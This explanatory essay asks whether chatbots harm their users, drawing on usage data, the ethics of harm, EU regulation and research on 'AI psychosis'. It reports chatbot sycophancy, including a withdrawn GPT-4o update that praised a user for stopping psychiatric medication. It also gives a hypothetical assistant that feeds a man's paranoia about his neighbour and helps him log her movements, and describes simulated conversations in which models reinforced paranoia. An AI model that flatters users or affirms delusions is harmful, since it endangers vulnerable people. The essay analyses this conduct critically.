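# Do Chatbots and AI Assistants Harm the People Who Use Them?

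## What people use chatbots for, and what it means to harm someone

A chatbot, also called conversational AI, is software that people use by exchanging messages or speech with it. More than a billion people now use chatbots for homework, letters, recipes, medical questions or company. Researchers, legislators and the companies that sell chatbots disagree about whether this harms users, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the words "harm" and "typically" in different senses.

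A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a string of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give good responses, for example by having a second model grade its answers, and add constraints against dangerous responses. Many models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

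An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. The two differ in design and marketing, but users do not keep to the distinction. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people treat ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion, and those who treat it as a companion often talk to it about their mental health. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, concludes that lawmakers gain nothing by treating companion apps as a separate category, because the risks come from the language model and from design features that any chatbot may have. That is a sound reason for one law to cover both, but a weaker reason for treating research on one as research on the other, since people who download a companion app are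 mostly looking for company from the start.

### What people do with chatbots

ChatGPT is probably the most widely used chatbot, and its maker, OpenAI, publishes the most about its use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use it. It had about 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). These counts are somewhat higher than the true number of people, because one person can have two accounts or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in.

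About half of U.S. adults use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them daily, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% almost constantly. When Pew asked adults in February 2026 what they ever use chatbots for, 42% said searching for information, 20% medical advice, 10% emotional support or advice, and 4% companionship.

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Chatterji and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at OpenAI, analyzed actual messages instead. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted these messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No person read the messages. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations.

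Three kinds of use made up about 77% of the total. Practical guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas and questions about health and fitness, accounted for roughly 29%. In the year to mid-2025, seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. In most writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they had supplied. Programming made up 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the share of work messages kept falling through December 2025. Guidance, writing and information still lead in OpenAI's figures for the second quarter of 2026, while creating and analysing images and other media has grown to 7.8%.

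People who think worries about emotional use are overblown often quote the 1.9% figure. It is a good measure of the share of messages, but a poor guide to how many people have such conversations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they collected. Yet just a fifth of these users reported that they had never used AI for social purposes. And because users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, even 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

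The share also depends on the definition. Anthropic, which makes Claude, searched roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for ones seeking personal guidance, meaning the user asked what they should do in their own life. About 38,000, or 6%, qualified. That category includes careers, money, law and health as well as relationships, and Chatterji and colleagues would have classified many of the same conversations as practical guidance.

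Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT sample excludes users who gave an age under 18, opted out of sharing messages for training or were not logged in, along with deleted conversations and banned accounts. The data also exclude companion apps by design. These gaps are considerable. JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. People in distress may also be more likely than others to delete a conversation.

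Another estimate errs in the other direction, probably by more. Marc Zao-Sanders, a technology writer, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI in 2025. He worked from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues object that these sources are unlikely to represent users in general. They are surely right, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

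### Harm and the baseline

The comparative account of harm, the usual starting point in philosophy, holds that an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The comparison is with what would have happened, not with how the person was before. If someone's depression deepens over three months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, the chatbot harmed them only if they would have done better without it. A chatbot can also harm someone who recovers over those three months, if they would have recovered faster without it.

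A chatbot harms someone if their life goes worse with it than it would have gone without it, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two. If their life goes better, the difference is a benefit. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without, then compare the averages of the two groups. This gives the average effect, but not how much the effect varies from person to person. The average would be zero if the chatbot affected nobody, but also if it hurt a tenth of users and helped another tenth by the same amount.

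Philosophers have raised several objections to the comparative account, and the most relevant to chatbots is preemption. In one example, an assassin shoots a man dead, but if she had missed, a second assassin would have shot him a moment later. The victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the comparative account implies that the first assassin did not harm him, which almost nobody believes. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that they would have found on a web forum ten minutes later. Some philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, conclude that putting a person in a bad state is at least sometimes enough to harm them, whatever the alternative was. Others keep the comparison and say that the first assassin is guilty because of what she did to the man, whether or not it made a difference to how his life went. The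 comparative account is practical for research on chatbots because a trial can measure a difference between two groups, but it leaves doubt about whether a chatbot can be excused because the user would have found the same instructions anyway.

Whether a chatbot harmed someone depends on the baseline, meaning what the person would have done without it. Suppose a man comes home from a long flight and notices at one in the morning that his calf is swollen and sore. He asks a chatbot, which replies that the most likely cause is a strained muscle and that he should see a doctor if the pain lasts two days. He actually has a blood clot, and because he waits the two days, he reaches the hospital later than he should have.

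Whether the chatbot's answer harmed him depends on what he would have done without it. If he would have rung a doctor, who would have sent him to hospital that night, the chatbot harmed him. If he would have woken a friend, the friend might well have told him to sleep on it, in which case the chatbot made no difference. A search engine is harder to judge, because pages about blood clots after flights and pages about cramp are both easy to find. If he would have asked nobody and limped for a week, the chatbot helped him by getting him to hospital five days sooner.

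Some evidence indicates which baselines are realistic. Chatterji and colleagues regard seeking information on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search, so a search engine is the natural comparison for these messages, which make up about a quarter of the total. In medicine the alternative may be a clinician. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy, in *A medical ethics framework for conversational artificial intelligence*, note that chatbots replaced face-to-face care in some communities that health services find hard to reach. Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a time, and asked those who had gone two weeks without AI how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to friends, relatives, colleagues or others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. The true proportion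 is probably higher, because people were asked about their social lives, not about what they used instead of AI.

The baseline for a habit can also differ from the baseline for a single question. The man might have had nobody to ask on any one night, but over a year without a chatbot he might have found a regular doctor or become closer to the friend.

### Risk and wrong

A risk of harm is a chance that harm will follow. If the man with the sore calf had only strained a muscle, the assistant's reply did not harm him, but it did expose him to a risk, because he would have received the same reply if he had a clot. Studies that count worrying features in conversation records mostly measure risk in this sense, because the records do not show what users did after the conversation ended.

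To wrong a person is to treat them in a way they have a claim against, whether or not it leaves them worse off. If an employee of the company that runs an assistant reads a user's messages for amusement, and the user never finds out and nothing comes of it, the employee has wronged the user without harming them. A person can also be harmed without being wronged. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about her illness, receives an accurate and considerate answer, and lies awake for weeks. She is worse off than if she had not asked, but nobody has wronged her. It is doubtful whether software can wrong anyone, so when a chatbot misleads someone or discriminates against them, their claim is normally against the people who built or deployed it.

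Because of this, a trial that finds no harm leaves open whether users were wronged. If a company deceives its users about what it does with their conversations, their complaint stands even if a trial finds them just as happy as a control group.

### Ethical principles for AI

The common list of ethical principles for AI has five entries, four of which come from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out those four in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), as a framework that doctors and researchers could apply without first agreeing on a moral theory. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, compared six sets of AI principles from public bodies, professional associations and other groups, 47 principles in total. They found that most of these fitted under the four medical headings, and added a fifth heading for the rest.

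- Doing good (beneficence): AI should benefit people.
- Avoiding harm (non-maleficence): developers should prevent injury, whether from accident or misuse, and protect privacy and security.
- Respecting autonomy: people should keep the power to decide, including the power to decide which decisions they hand over to a machine.
- Fairness (justice): AI should not discriminate unfairly, and its benefits should be shared.
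- Explainability (Floridi and Cowls write "explicability"): people should be able to find out how a system works and who answers for it.

The principles of medical ethics suit chatbots better than they suit much other AI, since a chatbot often does part of an advisor's job. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy apply these principles to the risks of medical chatbots. The analogy is limited because, as Brent Mittelstadt pointed out in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, and can lose their licence, while software developers work under no comparable arrangement.

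Avoiding harm is one of the five principles. Autonomy, fairness and explainability largely concern wrongs, and a chatbot could violate all three without making any user worse off. The principles can also conflict. For example, respect for autonomy supports letting an adult spend every evening with an artificial partner, but a developer might limit the hours to protect them from harm.

### Three meanings of "typically harmful"

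"Chatbots are typically harmful" can mean that most conversations harm the user, that most users come to harm, or that the total harm across the population is large. An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose one conversation in a thousand harms the user, and each user has three conversations a day.

If one chatbot conversation in a thousand harms the user, then 99.9% are harmless, and chatbots are plainly not harmful when judged by their share of harmful conversations. The number of users harmed depends on how those conversations are spread. If every conversation carries the same independent chance of harm, a user who has three a day, or 1,095 a year, has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about two-thirds, of at least one harmful conversation that year, so most users come to some harm. If all the harmful conversations instead fall on 1% of users, those users have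 about two a week and the other 99% have none. In both cases, 1.2 billion users would have about 1.3 billion harmful conversations a year. How much that matters depends on how bad each one is and on whether one subtracts the good that the other conversations do.

Harm can also build up over many conversations, none of them harmful on its own, so counting bad conversations would miss it. A student who lets an assistant draft every essay may get a good answer every time and still end the year a worse writer than they would otherwise have been.

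People who call chatbots harmless are usually judging single conversations, most of which are about spelling, recipes and spreadsheets. Those who say that serious harm is real but rare are counting the users harmed, and they expect to find few. Others think ordinary use does a little harm to very many people. They are concerned mainly with the total harm, and can accept that nearly every conversation is fine and that hardly any user would notice the harm.

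## The view that chatbots are harmless and AI ethics hardly concerns them

People who regard chatbots as harmless usually reason that a chatbot only produces text, and that text has no effect until a person decides to act on it. They think AI ethics matters for software that grants loans or shortlists job applicants, but has little bearing on software that answers questions. Few authors have defended this whole position in print, but its separate steps have able defenders, most of whom were writing about other subjects, such as free speech, older media or drug regulation.

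### Words and decisions

The case for this view starts from the examples lawmakers give to explain why AI needs rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the EU's main law on AI, mentions hiring decisions and applications for public benefits, where people may be unable to find out whether a system has treated them unfairly. Its examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people for credit. In each of these, an institution uses AI to decide something about a person who did not choose the system and cannot decline the result, such as a loan applicant who is turned down because a credit model scored her too low.

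A chatbot's user is in a better position. She started the conversation, she can read the whole answer, and nothing happens if she closes the window. This contrast has a philosophical basis in T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), which argues that the state may not restrict speech merely because it gives listeners false beliefs or persuades them that a harmful act is worth doing. In Scanlon's view, autonomous people weigh what they hear and make up their own minds, so they are responsible for acting on it. He was writing about human speakers, but if his argument also applies to chatbots, the man who waited two days with a swollen calf is responsible for the delay.

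Ordinary use also seems to support this conclusion. Most messages to ChatGPT ask for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and it is hard to see what a principle of fairness would add to a conversation about a recipe.

But Scanlon's argument is about what the law may restrict, and he accepted that speech can cause the harms he listed. He also gave up the principle in 1979 because it was too broad and would rule out some reasonable laws, such as those on advertising. His argument therefore gives limited support to the claim that chatbots do no harm.

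Outside philosophy, the view is mostly assumed rather than argued for. *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021), an opinion written by France's national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) at the prime minister's request, describes the public's responses to a call for contributions. Some responses treated a chatbot as an innocuous automatic tool, and some respondents saw nothing immoral in insulting one, reasoning that it has no more feeling than a car or a refrigerator. That comparison shows at most that users cannot wrong the chatbot, and leaves open whether the chatbot harms them. Companies also market some companion apps as harmless entertainment, according to *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by Public Citizen, an American campaign group that considers these products unsafe.

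### Choice, past alarms and the cost of withholding

Most users also choose to return. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. A regulator who cut short a man's evening conversations with a chatbot because they were bad for him would be acting paternalistically, overriding his choice for his own good. Many economists would add that repeated choice is evidence of benefit. Someone who still uses an assistant after a year has a fair idea of how well it has served her.

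Repeated use is weaker evidence when a product forms habits. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut their use and gave some a tool for setting their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure does not transfer to chatbots, but it shows that millions of people can return to a product more often than they would like. Users may also judge a chatbot's answer poorly when they asked because they did not know the subject.

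Mill allowed more interference than people who cite him sometimes suppose. He thought an official could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. He also approved of labels on poisons and excluded children from his principle. His position leaves room for warnings and for stricter rules for minors. Most ethical principles for AI also apply to developers, and respect for autonomy is one of them. A company that tests its medical answers more carefully does not override anyone's choice. The charge of paternalism is therefore a much stronger objection to bans and time limits for adults than to the principles.

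Defenders of chatbots can also point to a long record of exaggerated alarm. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The psychologist Amy Orben discusses the study in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) and argues that each new medium sets off the same sequence, in which the public worries, politicians call for evidence, and researchers start almost from scratch. Public concern then moves to a newer technology before the researchers have good answers.

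This history is a good reason to distrust claims that rest on a few striking stories, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots are harmless, because on Orben's account an alarm can fade without anyone finding out whether it was justified. At least one recent alarm, about social media, was partly justified. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the fact that Facebook reached different American colleges at different times to estimate its effect on students. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure across people). That effect is small for the average student, and few students could have detected it in themselves.

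The last argument for the view is that people lose out when a useful tool is missing. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American rules on new drugs had hurt patients more by keeping useful drugs from them than they had helped by keeping out useless ones. Other economists disputed his estimates, but the problem is general. A patient who would have recovered with a drug that nobody sold doesn't know to complain, as a patient injured by a bad drug can.

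Even critics of chatbots accept that restricting them has drawbacks. CNPEN notes that medical chatbots are available all night, can help where doctors are scarce, and hear things that some patients would not tell a person. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, want developers to limit what chatbots talk about, but warn that filtering out everything risky could leave a chatbot inoffensive and useless. This is the best argument for the view that chatbots are harmless. If the man with the sore calf would otherwise have asked nobody, he would have lost five days had the chatbot refused all medical questions. But the argument depends on weighing harms against benefits, which nobody can do by assuming that one of them is zero.

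### Chatbots under EU law

European law partly reflects the contrast between words and decisions. The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, lists four risk levels and the dates on which the rules apply.

| Level | Main rule | When a chatbot belongs here | Applies from |
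|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the system | It manipulates people harmfully or exploits their vulnerabilities | February 2025 |
| High risk | The provider must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight | Its provider intends it for a listed use, such as sorting job applications | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency risk | The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It converses directly with people | August 2026 |
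| Minimal risk | No specific duties | Hardly ever, because conversation itself brings the duty to disclose | – |

Providers of most chatbots therefore have one main duty under the Act, which is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that users must learn this no later than their first interaction. The duty covers customer-service bots, general assistants and companion apps, and the notice must suit children where they may use the system. Providers need not give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with a machine. The stated purpose is to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and trust it to the right degree. This fits the view that chatbots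 are harmless, because the law largely leaves further decisions to users once they know what they are talking to.

Recent amendments have temporarily widened the gap between the levels. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the change to 27 July 2026. The amending regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, but it did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. It also added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect in December 2026.

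The Act is not a finding that chatbots are safe. The European Commission stresses that a provider who complies with the disclosure rule may still be breaking the law, since the same chatbot can also be classed as high-risk or prohibited. Companies that develop general-purpose models, including the language models inside chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025.

An assistant may also be high-risk because it has so many uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising invites them. The draft is not binding. If the Commission keeps this rule, many assistants could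 be classified as high-risk, mainly because a recruiter might use them to rank applicants and hardly because of what they tell a user about her marriage.

Kempt and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the Act on similar grounds. That version would have classed a chatbot built for education as high-risk, but not a general-purpose chatbot that could hold the same conversation with the same pupil. They cite Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which argued that general-purpose chatbots had been deliberately kept at the lower level and pointed to lobbying by Microsoft and Google. If that is right, the classification is weak evidence of how lawmakers judged the risk.

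On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules for very large services in a second EU law, the Digital Services Act, the first time it had done so for a chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), OpenAI has four months to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being. But the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that this leaves most of its conversations uncovered. The rules should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but they may not when she goes on to discuss whom she should vote for. That distinction is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because the second conversation is more likely to change her vote.

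### ELIZA and the influence of language

The first chatbot gave reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program, ELIZA, in a 1966 paper. It looked for keywords in the user's text, split the sentence around the highest-ranking one, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who helps patients find their own answers without directing them. He chose this role because such a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world.

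Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program, although she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. When he proposed recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA to examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists saw the program as the beginning of automated therapy.

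These are anecdotes from one laboratory, and Weizenbaum did not show that ELIZA harmed anyone. The secretary may have enjoyed the conversation. But her case undermines the idea that people treat a chatbot as a mere tool once they know it is one. She already knew ELIZA was a program, so an on-screen notice saying so would have told her nothing new. Today's chatbots are far better at conversation than ELIZA was, so they probably produce at least as much attachment.

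CNPEN reached the same conclusion about disclosure. It recommends telling users that they are talking to a machine, and expects this to reduce but not eliminate their tendency to see human traits in it. Some people become emotionally involved anyway, whether seriously or for fun.

The committee argues more broadly that people have always attributed thoughts and intentions to whatever speaks to them, from oracles to toys. A person can answer for what they say, whereas a chatbot has no experience of what it describes and cannot take responsibility. Users still absorb ideas and beliefs from its language, and these become part of how they see their own lives. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why an old friend has stopped calling, and it suggests that the friend is "setting boundaries". Even if she follows no advice, she may think of the friendship in those terms for years.

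If CNPEN is right, a chatbot's answer may already have changed how a user thinks about a decision by the time she chooses whether to use it, so it is too simple to say that she chooses freely. The committee offers little evidence of how often this happens or how strong the effect is. It acknowledged that scientific studies were scarce, and it wrote in 2021, when most chatbots still followed strategies that their developers had fixed in advance. Books and friends also influence people through language, often for the better. The argument is a good reason to reject "only words" as a defence, but it does not establish that the influence is harmful.

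### Do the principles apply only to decisions?

The argument that AI ethics principles do not apply to chatbots because chatbots do not make decisions needs two premises, and both have problems. The factual premise, that chatbots make no decisions about people, is true of most conversations but false when an employer has an assistant rank job applicants. It is also becoming less accurate as companies turn chatbots into agents, programs that carry out tasks. The Commission's guidelines on disclosure cover agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts and buy things. A user can ignore a bad flight suggestion more easily than a ticket that an agent has already bought.

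Ethical principles for AI also apply to systems that only give advice, so the other premise, that they concern only systems that make decisions, is mistaken whatever chatbots turn out to do. Four of the five principles come from medical ethics, and much of a doctor's work is advice. The doctor explains the options and the patient chooses, which is why medical ethics includes duties to describe risks honestly and to obtain consent. Bad advice can make a person less able to decide well, even when the decision remains hers. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that generate content or recommendations, as well as those that make decisions.

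People who give advice can be at fault even when others are free to ignore it. If a pharmacist carelessly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together when the combination is dangerous, she is at fault even though the customer could have disregarded her. His freedom may reduce her share of the responsibility, particularly if he ignored an obvious warning, but it does not remove it. A company that offers a chatbot as a source of advice can be at fault in the same way, although the chatbot itself cannot.

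The range of a chatbot's uses also makes it harder to exempt it from AI ethics on the grounds that most of them are mundane. Kempt and colleagues compare chatbots with hammers. A hammer can kill someone, but it counts as a safe tool because it is safe when people use it for its purpose. But a general-purpose chatbot is meant for conversation about almost anything, so a question about medicines falls within its purpose as much as a question about spelling. A woman may ask an assistant to polish an email and, half an hour later, whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The quality of the email is very little evidence of the quality of the second answer, though it may well make her trust that answer more.

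These objections do not rule out a more modest view, that the principles apply to every conversation but require very little in most of them. Developers do not need an ethics review for a spelling correction, and CNPEN itself favours proportionate, case-by-case judgements. But even this view does not follow from harmlessness alone, because deception or a breach of privacy can wrong users without harming them.

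How far the modest version holds depends on facts about users. For Scanlon, being autonomous includes weighing what one hears. Whether users weigh what a chatbot tells them depends on how often they check its answers before acting on them and whether they notice errors. To support the claim that people who keep returning must be benefiting, researchers would need to compare their chatbot use with what they would have done instead. To show that mundane use is safe, researchers would need to follow users for months rather than judge single conversations.

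## The view that serious harm is rare and falls on a few vulnerable people

Several psychiatrists who study chatbots think most people use them safely but a few come to serious harm. They worry mainly about delusions, which are false beliefs held with complete conviction, and also about mania and suicide. They think these outcomes arise when a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot for hours at a time and the chatbot keeps agreeing. The popular name for the result is "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

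John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Hart for *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Time, 2025) that a chatbot is unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors. He added that people may not know they have such risk factors. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Hart that time spent with the chatbot seems to be the biggest single factor. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis of Columbia University says the average person generally need not worry. He thinks chatbots strengthen unusual ideas that people already have, rather than create them. Hudon, in *Reports of 'AI psychosis' are emerging*, also sees the danger in a small group of people who have a psychotic disorder or are at high risk of one.

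Others leave more room for exceptions. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. His colleague Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says such cases are rare and more likely in people with existing problems, but thinks there is evidence that they can also occur in people without them. He says these users typically talk to a chatbot for hours, often instead of seeing people, sleeping or eating.

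This view fits the stress-vulnerability model of mental illness, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. According to the model, psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a person can cope with, and some people can cope with less because of their genes, early trauma or habits of thought. Hudon and Stip (2025) start from this model in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. They regard long, emotional conversations with a chatbot as a new source of stress, partly because they can make people lose sleep.

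The combination is more common if its parts tend to occur together. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in 20 is vulnerable, one in 20 talks to a chatbot for hours a day, and one in 20 has a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. If these conditions are unrelated, one user in 8,000 meets all three. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that vulnerability may lead people to use chatbots intensively. If half of vulnerable users talk for hours a day, and the chatbot becomes that agreeable with half of those, one user in 80 meets all three.

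### Why chatbots agree with their users

Chatbots are agreeable partly because of how developers train them. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) write in *Technological folie à deux* that the raters' biases enter the model this way. People tend to favour information that supports their existing beliefs, and they prefer comforting conclusions. Suppose a man writes that he is leaving his job to sell candles. One answer praises his courage and another asks how he will pay the rent. If raters choose the praise slightly more often across many such cases, the model learns to praise.

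Developers want answers that are accurate and good for users in the long run, but they can't measure that directly, so they train models on approval instead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users reported that it flattered them extravagantly. In one widely shared example, the model congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

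A vulnerable person's risk depends partly on which model they use. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes. Developers can also reduce such behavior. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions.

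### How a belief hardens

Suppose a man who has been sleeping badly asks an assistant whether his neighbour pointed her new doorbell camera at his front door on purpose. The assistant replies that his unease makes sense and that people rarely choose a camera angle by accident. He then mentions that she put her bins out just as he left for work. The assistant answers that this, together with the camera, could mean she is tracking his movements. The next evening he asks how to find out what she has recorded, and the assistant helps him make a list of dates.

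Nobody checked the claim about the camera angle, but the second answer and the list of dates both rely on it. This can happen because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the assistant has a memory feature, the claim may also carry over into new conversations. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a literature review, argues that delusional content in a conversation biases later replies towards the delusion, whereas a therapist can compare a patient's account with the outside world. The review calls this a structural vulnerability of current chatbots. That is too strong if it means that a model must go along with the user, since developers can train a model to question what it reads.

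The assistant's answer seems to the man like a second opinion, although it is mostly his own suspicion in more confident language. His sister might have told him that half the street has the same camera, but she laughed when he first raised it, and he now finds the assistant easier to talk to. Hudon and Stip think that lonely users in particular can lose this kind of outside correction. They contrast this with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist is sympathetic but asks questions that help the patient test the belief.

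Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that two other features of chatbots add to the effect of sycophancy: they copy a user's wording and style, and they can build an explanation around the details of one person's life. Chatbots will also keep discussing a subject long after a friend would have tired of it. People have long built delusions around new media, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* gives radio and television as examples, but a chatbot can answer a user's questions, which a radio could not do.

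Girgis describes conviction as a scale from 1 to 100% and counts only complete conviction as a delusion. If the assistant raised the man's conviction from 20% to 30%, his sister could probably still talk him out of the belief. Girgis regards the step from 99% to 100% as the worst case, because he thinks psychosis is then irreversible, though often treatable.

Dohnány and colleagues tested this feedback loop in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the researchers varied how paranoid this employee was at the start. A second copy played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy rated each message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the simulated user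 (regression coefficient 0.37), and vice versa (0.45). But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that the loop can occur in text that models produce, but because no humans took part, it doesn't show how real users would respond.

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, because in the classic cases a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone without it, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a fair objection to the name, but it does not rule out the mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand when they write about chatbots, and the loop requires only that a chatbot's replies build on what the user has written.

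### Protecting people and situations

If severe harm requires a vulnerable person, long use and an agreeable chatbot, then changing any one of these should help, and most users can be left alone. Some proposals focus on the person. Girgis proposes that clinicians and families limit the time a patient spends with a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues suggest questions for clinicians to ask, such as whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people have questioned. Ricardo Twumasi, who teaches psychosis studies at King's College London, told Hart that users could write a "digital advance directive", setting limits for themselves while they are well. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might tell her assistant not to discuss investments with her after midnight. This would hardly be paternalistic, since she chose the limit herself.

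Other safeguards respond to the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues recommend safeguards that become stricter when software detects signs that a user is vulnerable or that the chatbot is reinforcing a belief. Hudon and Stip propose prompts that encourage users to test their beliefs. The assistant in the doorbell example might have asked whether other houses on the street had the same camera. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would start prompting users to take breaks during long sessions.

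Developers can also look for dangerous conversations before they release a model. Hamilton Morrin, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, wants companies to simulate conversations with vulnerable users and flag replies that might confirm delusions. Because such tests will miss some problems, Dohnány and colleagues also want a central system for reporting cases, like the Yellow Card scheme that British doctors and patients use to report side effects of medicines.

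### Who is vulnerable?

One objection is that vulnerable people are not a small, fixed group. Hudon and Stip include loneliness, past trauma and using chatbots alone or at night among the possible risk factors. Most people are lonely or short of sleep at some point, so someone who is safe now may become vulnerable after a divorce, for example. Girgis himself says most people, if not all, have some unusual ideas that would register on psychiatrists' rating scales. Augustin and colleagues add that when a previously healthy person develops delusions, the relevant weakness may be an ordinary one, such as preferring information that confirms what they already think.

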